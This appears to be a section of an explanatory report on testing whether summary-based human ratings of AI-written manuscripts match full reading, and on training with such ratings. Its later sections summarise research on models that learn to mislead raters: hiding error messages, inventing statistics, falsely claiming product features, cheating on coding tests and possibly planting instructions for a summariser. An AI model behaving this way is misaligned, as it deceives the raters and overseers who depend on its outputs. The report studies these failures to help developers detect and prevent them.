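A rater who saw only the two reports might well prefer A, which gives a clear answer and a cause. A process summary such as "loaded the orders, cleaned the data, calculated the averages" would not help much, because it describes both runs and sounds sensible. The template shows that A's cleaning removed the orders that mattered most. If those 100 parcels hadn't arrived by 10 April, each had taken at least ten days, so the March average was at least (900 × 3.8 + 100 × 10) / 1,000 = 4.42 days, and deliveries had become slower.

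The rater can confirm this by opening step 9 of A's log and step 7 of B's. They should also question B's assumption, since a missing date could mean that someone forgot to record a delivery.

A summary should keep its empty sections and mark them "none found". When a run had few listed assumptions, some participants in the third Microsoft study suspected that its summary was incomplete. Raters can't suspect that a section is incomplete if the summary leaves it out.

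None of these studies tested the five parts together, and the template could produce the same false confidence as the green ticks. To guard against this, each summary could leave the status of a requirement blank for the rater to fill in from the log. In the delivery example, a rater who had to fill in the status of "count every order" would find the 100 missing orders.

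## Testing summary-based preferences against full reading

Before relying on summaries, a developer needs to know whether raters would have chosen the same outputs after reading them in full. Measuring raters' confidence or their agreement with one another won't answer this, because several experiments have found that AI help can raise either one while also changing people's answers.

### How AI help changes subjective judgements

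In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) report an experiment they preregistered by recording their hypotheses before collecting the data. The participants (350 or 410, depending on the version of the paper) labelled quotes from recorded conversations. The main set had 200 quotes from New Yorkers talking about COVID-19 and vaccines, and 20 possible themes, such as "not wanting to get the virus". Five people labelled each quote, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

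One group worked without help. Three others saw themes suggested by GPT-4, shown as a line of text, a line of text labeled as AI-generated, or highlighted options in the form.

| | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per quote | 54 s | 66 to 79 s |
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five people also chose | 40% | 81% to 87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people also chose | 8% | 28% to 38% |
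| GPT-4's accuracy score, with the people's labels as the answer key | 0.47 | 0.79 |

Schroeder and colleagues had predicted that suggestions would make people faster, but the suggestions didn't. Part of the aided groups' extra time may have gone to a question only they had to answer, about how useful the suggestions were. The aided groups felt more confident and thought they understood the task better. They failed attention checks about as often as the unaided group, so they weren't just clicking through without paying attention.

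The last row of the table shows how this can ruin a test. The score runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and wrong labels. GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns, but they scored far higher when the people who wrote the answer key had seen its suggestions. A developer who lets the full readers see the AI's summaries or notes would make the same mistake, because the full readers would then agree more with the summary raters even if the summaries were no better.

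GPT-4's suggestions clearly changed the labels. Unaided majorities found the theme "basing decisions on data" in 4 of the 200 quotes, while majorities who saw the suggestions as text found it in 19. A health department trying to learn why people got vaccinated could have drawn different conclusions from the two sets of labels. The aided labels might have been better, since the task was hard and unaided people often disagreed, and the experiment can't rule this out.

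AI summaries in search results are a closer comparison than suggested labels, because a label gives an answer while a summary only describes the material. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search pages about debated health issues. Some pages had an AI summary that emphasised benefits, some had one that emphasised harms, and some had none.

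Summaries about harms and summaries about benefits both moved people's attitudes in the direction of the summary, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. If attitudes follow a bell curve, the average person who saw a summary leaned further in its direction than about 60% of the people who saw none. Only the summaries about harms clearly changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported.

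Summaries about benefits had more influence on people who knew little about the issue. Raters who compare new manuscripts know nothing about them beforehand, so they may be easy to influence too. However, the summaries in this experiment were deliberately one-sided, and a neutral summary should have less effect. The comparison group saw only search results, so the experiment doesn't show what they would have thought after reading the articles.

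A smaller study, *ChatGPT, why can't anyone afford a house?* (Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues, 2026), had the same annotators work with and without AI help. They first labelled a set of social media comments about housing themselves, for example by how worried the writer seemed, and then corrected an AI's labels on a second set. They agreed with one another much more on the second set and used the labels in different proportions. The AI's own labels showed no similar shift between the two sets, so differences between the comments probably don't explain the change. But the aided round came second, so practice may also have raised agreement.

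### A pilot that found little change

A study of video labelling had a more encouraging result. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (ICML 2026), Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo had 18 volunteers divide videos into segments and label each segment as normal or abnormal. Each volunteer worked on five videos with segments suggested by a model and five without. The suggestions cut the average time by 23%, and 72% of the volunteers were faster with them.

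Volunteers who had suggestions agreed with one another more than those who didn't (0.67 against 0.62, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match). But both groups matched the consensus about equally well, scoring 0.64 with suggestions and 0.63 without. Gutiérrez and colleagues therefore saw no large shift away from human consensus.

The weakness is how they defined the consensus. An earlier version of the paper, *An Evaluation of Hybrid Annotation Workflows on High-Ambiguity Spatiotemporal Video Footage* (2025), explains that the consensus combined the labels of all six people who worked on a video, three of whom had seen the suggestions. If the suggestions had biased those three in one direction, they would also have biased the consensus, and the aided volunteers could still have matched it well. Comparing the aided volunteers with only the three unaided ones would have been a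 better test.

The time saved is more convincing because each volunteer worked both with and without suggestions, in random order. The difference in tasks probably explains why suggestions saved time here but not in the study by Schroeder and colleagues. Correcting the suggested start and end of a video segment is quicker than marking them from scratch. Someone labelling a quote has to read it with or without suggestions, and the suggestions add more to read.

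### Summaries against full texts since 1998

For decades, researchers have compared the judgements people make from summaries with those they make from full texts, mostly by asking whether a document is relevant to a topic. The first large test was SUMMAC, which the US government ran in 1998. *The TIPSTER SUMMAC Text Summarization Evaluation* (Mani, House and colleagues, 1999) describes how 51 professional analysts judged newspaper articles of 300 to 2,700 words, or summaries of them by 16 computer systems. Most of the systems copied sentences from the article.

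In one task, analysts decided whether an article was relevant to a given topic. The organisers compared the analysts' answers with existing judgements by people who had read the full articles.

| What the analysts read | Average time | Correct when they said "relevant" | Relevant articles they recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 59 s | 83% | About 59% |
| Summary with no length limit | 33 s | 80% | About 56% |
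| Summary a tenth as long as the article | 20 s | 79% | About 44% |
| First tenth of the article | 23 s | 81% | About 31% |

Summaries with no length limit nearly halved the time analysts took and reduced accuracy only slightly. With the shorter texts, analysts missed many more relevant articles, but they were still right about 80% of the time when they called one relevant. A short summary often left out the passage that made an article relevant, but it seldom made an irrelevant article look relevant.

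In another task, analysts sorted articles into one of five categories or "none of the above". NIST's *TIPSTER Text Summarization Evaluation Conference* (2000) reports that using summaries a tenth as long as the article cut the time taken by 40% and the accuracy score by 14%. The drop in accuracy was not statistically significant, and NIST describes the summary judgements as almost as accurate as those from full texts. However, the study could not rule out a real loss of that size, which could matter a good deal to a developer.

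Even analysts who all read the full articles didn't agree very well. Their agreement was 0.38 on the relevance task and 0.29 on the sorting task, where 0 is the level expected by chance. A test of summaries therefore has to measure how often people who read the full text agree with each other. Otherwise, ordinary disagreement between readers will look like a flaw in the summaries.

Mohtadi and colleagues (2025) used AI models as judges. GPT-4o's relevance labels matched official human labels about equally well whether it read summaries or full documents. In one collection, agreement was 0.490 with 80-token summaries and 0.481 with full documents. The official human judges, who had read the full documents, labeled 68.3% of that collection's documents irrelevant. GPT-4o was more lenient, and summaries made it stricter, which brought its labels closer to theirs. Summaries can therefore improve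 a judge's results by offsetting an existing bias. The benefit could disappear or become a loss with a different judge, so results from AI judges are a poor guide to how summaries affect people.

The most direct recent comparison with human judges is the fact-checking study by Roitero and colleagues, which found similar accuracy with full web pages and with AI summaries. The 95% interval for the difference in average error was −0.17 to 0.11 points on the six-level truth scale, which is narrow enough to rule out a large loss of accuracy. However, participants first saw only titles and short extracts, and had to click to open a page or its summary. Those in the full-page group didn't have to read any page to the end, so the study compares summaries with access to full pages rather than with full reading.

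### The missing comparison for manuscripts

No published study seems to have had some people choose between whole manuscripts by reading them and others choose by reading summaries. The closest studies each cover only part of the question.

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) had seven students read and compare 60 pairs of short stories, but nobody judged them from summaries. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) had trained writers and general readers compare excerpts. *SemEval-2026 Task 4* (2026) used story summaries, but it asked which of two stories was more similar to a third, not which was better.

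Yang and Jin had ratings from people who had read whole books, but only AI models judged the summaries. They also tried giving models whole books. On the books short enough to fit, GPT-4o's scores correlated at only 5.5 with readers' ratings, compared with 13.4 when it worked from summaries of all the books in the test set. The models are now old, and the two sets of books were not identical. Still, the result is a warning against saving money by replacing people who read the full text with an AI model. If the model disagreed with the summary raters, the developer wouldn't know which was wrong.

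### A test with 100 pairs

A developer can run the missing comparison with the following procedure.

1. **Draw pairs at random.** Take them from the outputs that raters will actually judge. Hand-picked pairs are often easier to tell apart, which makes summaries look better than they are.
2. **Write down the suspected bias.** Before anyone votes, have someone outside the test mark the more plot-driven text in each pair.
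3. **Use separate groups.** Assign raters at random to read either the full texts or the summaries, and don't let anyone judge the same pair both ways.
4. **Get two full readers for each pair.** They should work independently and see no summaries, critiques or AI verdicts. One summary rater per pair is enough to start with.
5. **Vary the order.** Choose at random, for each rater, which text comes first.
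6. **Check that the full readers finished.** Ask a few questions about the later chapters after they have chosen.
7. **Compare the choices.** Count how often a summary rater agrees with a full reader, how often the two full readers agree, and which kind of text wins when the summary rater and the full reader disagree.

The third step uses separate groups, unlike the 2005 test by Dorr and colleagues, in which the same people judged from both the summary and the full text. The survey *Automatic text summarization* (2019) calls this same-person measure relevance prediction. Using the same people removes differences in taste, but someone who has chosen a novel from its summary knows how it ends and may want to justify the choice, so they no longer read it as a new reader would. Separate groups avoid this problem, and having a second person read the full text shows how much people differ even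 when both read everything.

The order of the texts matters because people can favour whichever they see first. In *SemEval-2026 Task 4*, annotators picked the first story about 58% of the time. De Langis and colleagues found no such bias among people comparing short AI responses, so a developer can't predict whether raters will have it. If the order is randomised, the bias adds noise but doesn't favour either text overall.

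Full readers have a strong incentive to cheat, since the task takes 12 hours and a chatbot can summarise both books in a minute. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* asked participants to read only excerpts, and still excluded some for using AI to write the reasons for their choices. A full reader who secretly relies on a summary will tend to agree with the summary raters, which makes the summaries look better than they are. de Langis and colleagues recommend asking questions about the later parts of a text to encourage people to finish it. For novels, the questions should cover small details that a summary would leave out.

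### What the agreement rates mean

Suppose a developer tests 100 pairs of outputs, with two full readers for each pair. The full readers agree with each other on 80 pairs. Summary raters agree with one of the two full readers, picked at random for each pair, on 78.

The margin of error for 78 out of 100 is

1.96 × √(0.78 × 0.22 / 100) ≈ 0.08

or about 8 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 86%. Halving the margin would take four times as many pairs.

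The 78% should be compared with the 80%, not with 100%. Suppose each pair has a better text, meaning the one that most careful readers would favour, and each full reader picks it with probability a. If their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

a² + (1 − a)² = 0.80, which gives a ≈ 0.89

Let s be the probability that a summary rater picks the better text. The same reasoning gives

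s × a + (1 − s) × (1 − a) = 0.78, which gives s ≈ 0.86

Summary raters are therefore correct about 86% of the time and full readers about 89%. Even perfect summary raters would agree with a full reader on only about 89% of pairs, because the full reader is wrong on the rest.

These figures look good but are less precise than they seem. Even if the 80% is exactly right, the margin of error on the 78% allows s to be anywhere from 76% to 96%.

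They also assume that every pair is equally hard. Suppose instead careful readers always agree on 60 of the pairs, and the other 40 are a matter of taste, with each text equally likely to win. Two full readers would then agree on all 60 clear pairs and about 20 of the others, again making 80. Summary raters would also agree with a full reader on about 20 of the 40, so to reach 78 they must have matched on 58 of the 60 clear pairs, or 97%. The same results could therefore mean that summaries cause a few errors on all kinds of pairs, or that they cause almost none on pairs with a clear answer. Having more people read some of the pairs would help distinguish these cases.

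Adding a second summary rater for each pair takes little time, about 33 hours in total for manuscripts. In both of these cases, two summary raters would agree on about 76% of the pairs. If they agreed on 90% instead, they would probably be making the same errors, ones that the full readers don't make.

### Which way the disagreements go

Summary raters and full readers disagreed on 22 pairs. Suppose the summary rater chose the more plot-driven text in 17 of these. The table shows one way the full results could look.

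| | Summary rater chose the plot-driven text | Summary rater chose the other text |
|---|---|---|
| Full reader chose the plot-driven text | 43 | 5 |
| Full reader chose the other text | 17 | 35 |

If summaries added only random error and didn't favour either kind of text, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 17 to 5, in either direction, would then be about 0.017. This is good evidence of systematic error, which collecting more summary-based preferences can't remove.

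Summary raters picked the plot-driven text in 60 of the 100 comparisons, and full readers picked it in 48. When the full reader chose the plot-driven text, the summary rater agreed 90% of the time (43 of 48), compared with 67% (35 of 52) when the full reader chose the other text. The overall agreement rate did not reveal this difference, since 78% is so close to 80%.

The p-value of 0.017 is valid only if the developer chose the comparison in advance. Pairs of novels can be sorted in many ways, such as by length, humour, genre or number of characters. A developer who tries ten unrelated ways has about a 40% chance of getting at least one p-value below 0.05 by luck. Someone who notices the plot-driven pattern only after seeing the results should confirm it on new pairs.

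An even split is weaker evidence because 22 disagreements is a small sample. Even a 16 to 6 split would just miss the usual threshold, with a p-value of 0.052. If the plot-driven text really wins 70% of disagreements, a test with 22 of them will detect this less than a third of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 50 disagreements, or roughly 230 pairs at this rate. A developer who finds no significant bias in 100 pairs can't conclude that there is none. Similarly, the 14% loss in SUMMAC may have been real.

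A significant result also doesn't show which group was right. Full readers might have gotten tired and undervalued a good plot that the summary raters saw clearly. The developer can ask both groups to explain their choices on the 17 pairs. If full readers mostly mention the prose, and the summaries convey little of it, the summaries probably caused the disagreement.

### A cheaper test with short stories

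Full reading takes up nearly all the time. For 100 pairs of 90,000-word manuscripts, two full readers per pair need 2,400 hours in total, while one summary rater per pair needs about 33. With 10,000-word stories, reading a pair takes 80 minutes instead of 12 hours, so the full readers need about 267 hours in total.

The summaries also have to be shortened in proportion. A 2,500-word summary of a 90,000-word manuscript has one word for every 36 in the original. A summary of that length would be a quarter as long as a 10,000-word story, and raters would probably do well for that reason alone. At one word for every 36, the story's summary would be about 280 words.

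Even then, the cheaper test can miss several problems:

- **Faults that take hours to notice.** A reader may enjoy a repetitive style for 40 minutes and be sick of it after six hours.
- **Errors that build up in stages.** If the summariser works through novels in stages, a story that it can summarise in one pass won't show these errors.
- **Distant connections.** In a short story, a summariser is less likely to lose a detail that matters later, and a reader is less likely to forget it.
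- **Differences between readers.** Two people may agree less about a novel than about a story, because each has forgotten different parts of it by the end. The 80% from the stories would then be the wrong standard for manuscripts.

Most of these make summaries look better in the short-story test than they would be for manuscripts, but the test could also make them look worse. Many short stories have little plot and depend on tone and a few well-chosen sentences, which a 280-word summary can hardly convey. Summaries might fail on such stories and still work well enough for long adventure novels.

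Readers can also save time by comparing each manuscript with several others. A person who reads five manuscripts written from the same brief can compare all ten pairs after 30 hours, whereas reading ten separate pairs would take 120 hours. With ten sets of five manuscripts and two readers for each set, comparing 100 pairs would take 600 hours of reading. But these pairs carry less information than 100 separate ones, because a reader who dislikes one manuscript will probably reject it in all four of its pairs.

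The analysis has to allow for this, or the margin of error will look too small. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* dealt with a similar problem, since the same seven students judged every pair of stories. It used a statistical model that accounts for differences between readers and between pairs. A test with sets of five would also have to account for differences between manuscripts. Readers would need to take notes, because they may otherwise have forgotten the first book by the time they finish the fifth.

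A reasonable compromise is to test 100 pairs of stories and ten pairs of manuscripts, which takes about 507 hours of full reading. Ten pairs are far too few to estimate agreement, since the margin of error would be about 26 points, but they can reveal problems that the stories can't. Each full reader writes down the main reasons for their choice, and the developer checks whether a rater could have learned them from the summaries. If several readers say that a book lost their interest halfway through and nothing in its summary suggests this, the developer should have people read more manuscripts in full before relying on the results from the stories.

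## Training a model on summary-based preferences

Summaries that pass a test against full reading can still fail in training, because the test uses texts that the author model wrote before training. Training then changes the author model to get higher scores, which it may do by neglecting whatever the summaries leave out.

### Ten units of effort

Suppose an author model has 10 units of effort to spend on each manuscript. It puts x units into the plot and the rest into the prose, and a careful full reader values the result at

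√x + √(10 − x)

Because of the square roots, each extra unit adds less value than the one before. Full readers therefore reward an even split, which they value at √5 + √5 ≈ 4.47. Raters who read plot summaries judge by √x alone, so they reward putting all 10 units into the plot. Full readers value that manuscript at √10 ≈ 3.16, which is 29% less than the even split.

A test before training might show no problem. Suppose the untrained model always splits its effort evenly between plot and prose but often wastes some of it. One draft gets 4 units of effort for each and is worth 4.0, while another gets 2.25 units for each and is worth 3.0. The better draft also has the better plot, so summary raters and full readers agree. Training makes plot a poor guide to overall quality, because the author model can raise its score by moving effort from prose to plot.

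| Effort on plot | Score from plot summaries | Worth to a full reader | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 | None |
| 6 | 2.45 | 4.45 | 0.5% |
| 8 | 2.83 | 4.24 | 5% |
| 9 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 11% |
| 10 | 3.16 | 3.16 | 29% |

In this example, moving the last unit does more harm than moving the previous four combined, so light training or a strong penalty for drifting from the starting model would keep the harm small.

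Showing raters some of the prose also helps a great deal. If excerpts lead raters to give prose half the weight that full readers give it, training settles on 8 units for the plot, and the loss is only 5%. During training, the excerpts should come from random points, the same for both manuscripts. If the points were fixed, such as 10% and 30% of the way through, the author model could learn to polish only those pages. Fixed points are fine for a single comparison.

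The loss stops at 29% because the value of neglected prose in this formula can fall to zero but no lower. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses a more general model in which an AI has limited resources and its goal omits some of what a person values. It derives conditions under which pursuing such a goal indefinitely makes the overall result arbitrarily bad.

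### What the rater sees and what the rater believes

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, describe mathematically what happens when raters see only part of what they judge. The author model produces an output s, such as a manuscript or an agent's whole run. The rater sees an observation O(s), such as a summary, and forms a belief about the whole. The belief is a probability p(s′ | O(s)) for each output s′ that might lie behind the observation. If G(s) is what an output is really worth to the rater, then what it appears to be worth is the average over those possibilities:

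G_obs(s) = Σ p(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′)

The rater chooses according to the usual formula, with G_obs in place of the true worth, but standard training treats the choice as if the rater had seen everything. With enough comparisons, the reward model therefore learns G_obs, and training pushes the author model towards outputs that look good to the rater.

An output's overestimation error is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it doesn't. Its underestimation error is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs, or zero if it doesn't. In the earlier example, manuscript A is worth 14 but seems worth 12.5 from its plot summary, so its underestimation error is 1.5. Manuscript B is worth 13 but seems worth 14.5, so its overestimation error is 1.5.

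Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two kinds of failure, each relative to a reference model:

- **Deceptive inflation**: the author model's outputs look better on average than the reference model's, and raters overestimate them more.
- **Overjustification**: the author model's outputs are worth less on average than the reference model's, but raters underestimate them less.

Neither definition requires an intention to deceive. Lang and colleagues illustrate both with an AI agent that installs software while raters see only the log. In their example of deceptive inflation, the agent can hide error messages. If raters assume that a silent log means the agent skipped a step, they may prefer it to a log with an error, and training teaches the agent to hide its failures. In their example of overjustification, a successful installation is silent by default. If raters suspect that silence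 means the agent did nothing, training can teach it to print a long log that they would rather not read. In a novel, overjustification would be characters who keep explaining the themes aloud so that the themes reach the summary.

The same change in behaviour can count as either failure, depending on what raters assume about the prose they can't see. If they assume it is worth 2.24, as in an even split, the all-plot manuscript appears to be worth 5.40 but is worth 3.16, so training has caused deceptive inflation. If they assume it is worthless, they value the even split at only 2.24, half its true value, and the all-plot manuscript correctly at 3.16. Training has then removed their underestimation and made the book worse, which is overjustification.

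### The theorem and why it holds

According to the main theorem, if the truly best author model doesn't look best to raters, the one that does must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both compared with the truly best model.

The theorem assumes that the same output always produces the same observation and that raters follow the choice formula. It also assumes that training has unlimited comparisons and finds the highest-scoring behaviour, and that the learning method does not account for gaps in what raters see. The raters' beliefs depend on the observation but not on which author model produced the output.

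The proof starts from the fact that at least one of the two errors is zero for any output, so overestimation minus underestimation equals apparent worth minus true worth. This also holds for averages over many outputs. The author model that looks best has higher apparent worth and lower true worth than the truly best one, so apparent worth minus true worth must be larger for it. This difference can grow only if overestimation rises, underestimation falls, or both. A rise in overestimation together with higher apparent worth is deceptive inflation, and a fall in underestimation together with lower true worth is overjustification.

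In the effort example with a prose guess of 2.24, apparent worth rises by 0.93 and true worth falls by 1.31, so the gap between them grows by 2.24, all of it overestimation.

The theorem gives no estimate of the size of the loss, and real training may stop well before it reaches the highest-scoring behaviour. Lang and colleagues also show that the problem disappears if raters reason perfectly and know exactly how the author model behaves, though they call this assumption unrealistic. Such raters would infer from a superb plot that the model had no effort left for prose. Telling raters only that the prose has got worse wouldn't help, because they would lower their guess equally for both manuscripts and their preference would stay the same.

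### When a model writes the summary

Lang and colleagues assume that what raters see doesn't depend directly on the agent's actions. They set aside cases in which an AI reports its own results, such as an AI asset manager that tells clients their money is growing when it isn't.

A separate summariser that stays the same during training comes close to meeting this assumption, because its summary depends only on the manuscript. However, it can produce different summaries of the same manuscript, and the theorem requires a fixed observation. The author model also controls the text that the summariser reads, so it could learn to write chapters that summarise well, or even to include instructions to the summariser.

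If the author model summarises its own work, it can improve the summary without improving the manuscript. Raters in the effort example would then reward a description of a brilliant plot whether or not the book had one. The model could put no effort into plot or prose, and the loss could reach 100% instead of 29%. The plot summaries in that example kept the plot good only because they were true, so a developer has to keep checking summaries for false statements throughout training.

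A summary can also mislead by omission. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) defines interference as an action that leaves a person with a less informative observation than another available action would have. Leaving a weak ending out of a summary is an example, even if every remaining sentence is accurate. A separate summariser could also learn to do this if it is rewarded for summaries that make raters approve of the work.

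### A disputed experiment with hurried raters

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training can make wrong answers more convincing. One task was to answer a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argue for the answer, and the other was to write a short program. The rewards came from stand-ins for human judgement. Two reward models scored the answers, one trained on judgements of similar answers and the other on general chatbot preferences. The reward for programs depended on passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests.

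Afterwards, 35 people judged answers in up to three minutes each, and 10 students judged programs in up to ten minutes each. They didn't know whether the model had produced an output before or after training.

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Raters' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
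| Wrong outputs that raters accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that it fell by 1.8 points with the general reward, compared with the 9.4-point rise in approval. Raters spent as much time on the trained model's outputs as on the others, or slightly more, so laziness doesn't explain the result. The trained models gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers, sometimes with invented statistics, and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the raters' own tests. Models trained on true correctness misled people much less. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check a few outputs can be fooled in the same way.

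In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute the result. They found that neither reward model for the questions had access to the story. The program also cut the answering model's copy of the story so short that about 86% to 88% of questions were unanswerable. The model may therefore have learned to be persuasive because it had little chance to learn to answer correctly.

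When Chandna and colleagues used a newer model and gave both it and the reward model the full story, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They repeated only the version with the general reward and didn't rerun the human study. They found that cutting was less severe in the programming task, and they didn't retrain that model. They accept the broader claim that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

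In a reply included in a version of the critique on the web forum LessWrong, Wen's team defended the missing story as realistic, because people with little time can't check a long text either. This is a weak defence of the experiment as a test of ordinary training, but it makes the result more relevant to summaries, because a reward model that judges answers without the story is in much the same position as a rater who judges a novel without reading it. The effect may not always appear, though. When Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model and again withheld the story, the model learned very little, but its accuracy didn't fall as its reward rose.

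In *RLHS* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues trained shopping assistants on satisfaction ratings from a language model that played the customer and rated each conversation at its end. Satisfaction rose while the real value of the purchases fell below zero. One assistant claimed that two products had 8K resolution when none of the products did. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) similarly found that training raised both evaluators' ratings and the frequency of empty rhetoric and unverified claims.

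Liang and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by showing the simulated customer how the purchase turned out before asking for a rating. A developer could do something similar for an agent's work, for example by running the agent's code on new data and showing the rater the results before they choose. This is less useful for novels, because the rater would have to read the novel to judge how well it worked.

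### Training on what raters believed

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes interpreting feedback in light of what the rater believed. It discusses an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand. Some approved because the hand seemed to have grasped a ball, when the hand was only in front of the ball. A learning system given these raters' beliefs could infer that they like grasping, and reward grasping instead of placing the hand in front of the ball.

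This approach assumes that a rater judges an output by adding up its features, each weighted by how much the rater cares about it. The system estimates the weights using the features the rater believed were present, then applies them to the features the output actually has. For manuscripts, the system would estimate the weights for plot and prose from raters' choices, and a model that reads the whole text would score each manuscript on both.

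Summary-based preferences can't show how much raters value a feature if their beliefs about that feature never vary. Readers of plot summaries guess the same prose score for every manuscript, so they make the same choices whether they love good prose or don't care about it. Adding excerpts to some comparisons would help, because raters need to notice good and bad prose only some of the time.

The evidence so far is slight. Lang and colleagues tried belief-aware training on four versions of their installation examples, using simulated raters whose beliefs they knew exactly. Ordinary training failed in all four. Belief-aware training found the best behaviour in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. Nobody knows real raters' beliefs that precisely. Lang and Forré suggest estimating them with an AI model, for example by prompting it to think like a typical human evaluator,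 but they haven't tested this.

In a simpler version, the reward model learns from the summaries that raters read and only later scores full manuscripts. If it learns from the manuscripts instead, it may learn not to penalize bad prose, because the raters never saw that prose. Lang and Forré say that training on what raters saw could in theory carry over to full outputs if the summaries merely lack information. However, a reward model trained only on 2,500-word texts might score 90,000-word ones erratically, so this version also needs testing against the judgments of people who read the full manuscripts.

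### Full-reading audits during training

An audit here means a careful, full reading of a few outputs during training. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that training records can't replace such audits when an automatic check sometimes accepts wrong answers. The records would be identical if every accepted answer were right, so no analysis of them can reveal the errors. In their experiments, auditing some answers and correcting the training accordingly made accepted errors rarer and correct answers more common.

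*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies which outputs to audit when the budget is limited. Models wrote 16 answers to each programming problem, and answers earned a reward if they passed a basic test. A more thorough test could detect cheating, but the budget covered only a third of the passing answers. At the start, about a quarter of all answers involved cheating.

When audits started with the problems that had the fewest passing answers, cheating fell close to zero within about ten training steps. With audits in random order, 36% to 52% of answers still involved cheating late in training. The targeted audits also used about half as many thorough tests. They work better because training compares each answer with the others for the same problem, so it reinforces a lone passing answer much more strongly. With 16 answers, training reinforces a single pass nearly four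 times as strongly as it does each of eight passes.

The effectiveness of targeted audits also depended on the penalty for cheating. A passing answer earned 3.5 points and an ordinary failure earned 0.5. Targeted audits did no better than random ones when an answer caught cheating also earned 0.5 points, but they worked when it earned −2.5. In a second task, targeted audits did about as well as checking every passing answer, while using 28% as many thorough tests.

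Audits are also practical in large-scale training. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on two language models, describes regular audits of agents' logs throughout training. Runs with confirmed cheating earned no reward and stayed below 2% of the total, although that figure excludes undetected cheating.

None of these audits had people read long texts. For manuscripts, the closest equivalent to targeted auditing would be to read a book in full when its summary beats those of other books from the same brief by a wide margin. The developer would still need to have some randomly chosen pairs read in full to estimate how often summaries mislead raters overall.

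The developer should choose which pairs to audit only after the author model has written them and the raters have compared them. Then raters can't take extra care over those pairs, and the author model can't learn to write well only when someone will read the whole book. The audits add considerable time. Making 3,240 summary-based comparisons takes 1,080 hours, and having one person read 32 of those pairs in full adds 384 more.

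### New tests after each round

Developers often train in rounds, collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model each time. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains that a reward model trained on early outputs becomes less reliable as the author model improves, and that repeating the process is effective but expensive. New comparisons help the reward model predict raters' preferences, but if the raters still read only summaries, the new comparisons have the same gaps as the old ones.

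The developer therefore also has to repeat the test against full reading, using more than just pairs from the latest author model. By the end of training in the effort example, every manuscript has terrible prose. If the manuscripts differ mainly in plot, summary raters and full readers will agree on which is better, and the summaries will pass the test even though every book has become worse.

Comparing old and new manuscripts written from the same brief avoids this. With β = 1, summary raters would prefer the new all-plot manuscript over the old evenly split one 72% of the time, while full readers would prefer the old one 79% of the time. Reading twenty pairs takes 240 hours, and full readers should choose the old manuscript in about 16 of them. The developer could then return to the earlier author model and add excerpts to the summaries. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that letting people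 update an incomplete goal over time can improve results, which supports correcting the summaries between rounds.

### Giving doubtful comparisons less weight

A developer can also give less weight to comparisons that are likely to be wrong. Wu cites several methods for training on flipped or corrupted preference labels. With summaries, it is hard to know which labels to doubt. The obvious approach of discounting labels on which raters disagree would give extra weight to the choices of raters who share a misleading summary, because they tend to agree.

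Results from full reading are a better guide. In the invented test of 100 pairs, summary raters chose the more plot-driven text 60 times, and the full reader agreed with 43 of those choices, or 72%. They chose the other text 40 times, and the full reader agreed with 35 of those choices, or 88%. The developer can train the reward model to predict these percentages instead of treating every choice as certain. The target score gap in favor of the chosen text would then be 0.93 points when that text is the more plot-driven one and 1.95 points when it isn't.

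This removes the average bias towards plot, because the adjusted labels give plot-driven texts a 48% chance of winning, matching the full readers' choices, instead of 60%. The labels don't show which 17 of the 60 choices were wrong, so the reward model still learns little about prose. The percentages also come from manuscripts written before training. As training shifts the author model's writing from prose towards plot, summary-based choices of the more plot-driven book will probably be wrong more often, and the developer will need new full readings to find out how often.
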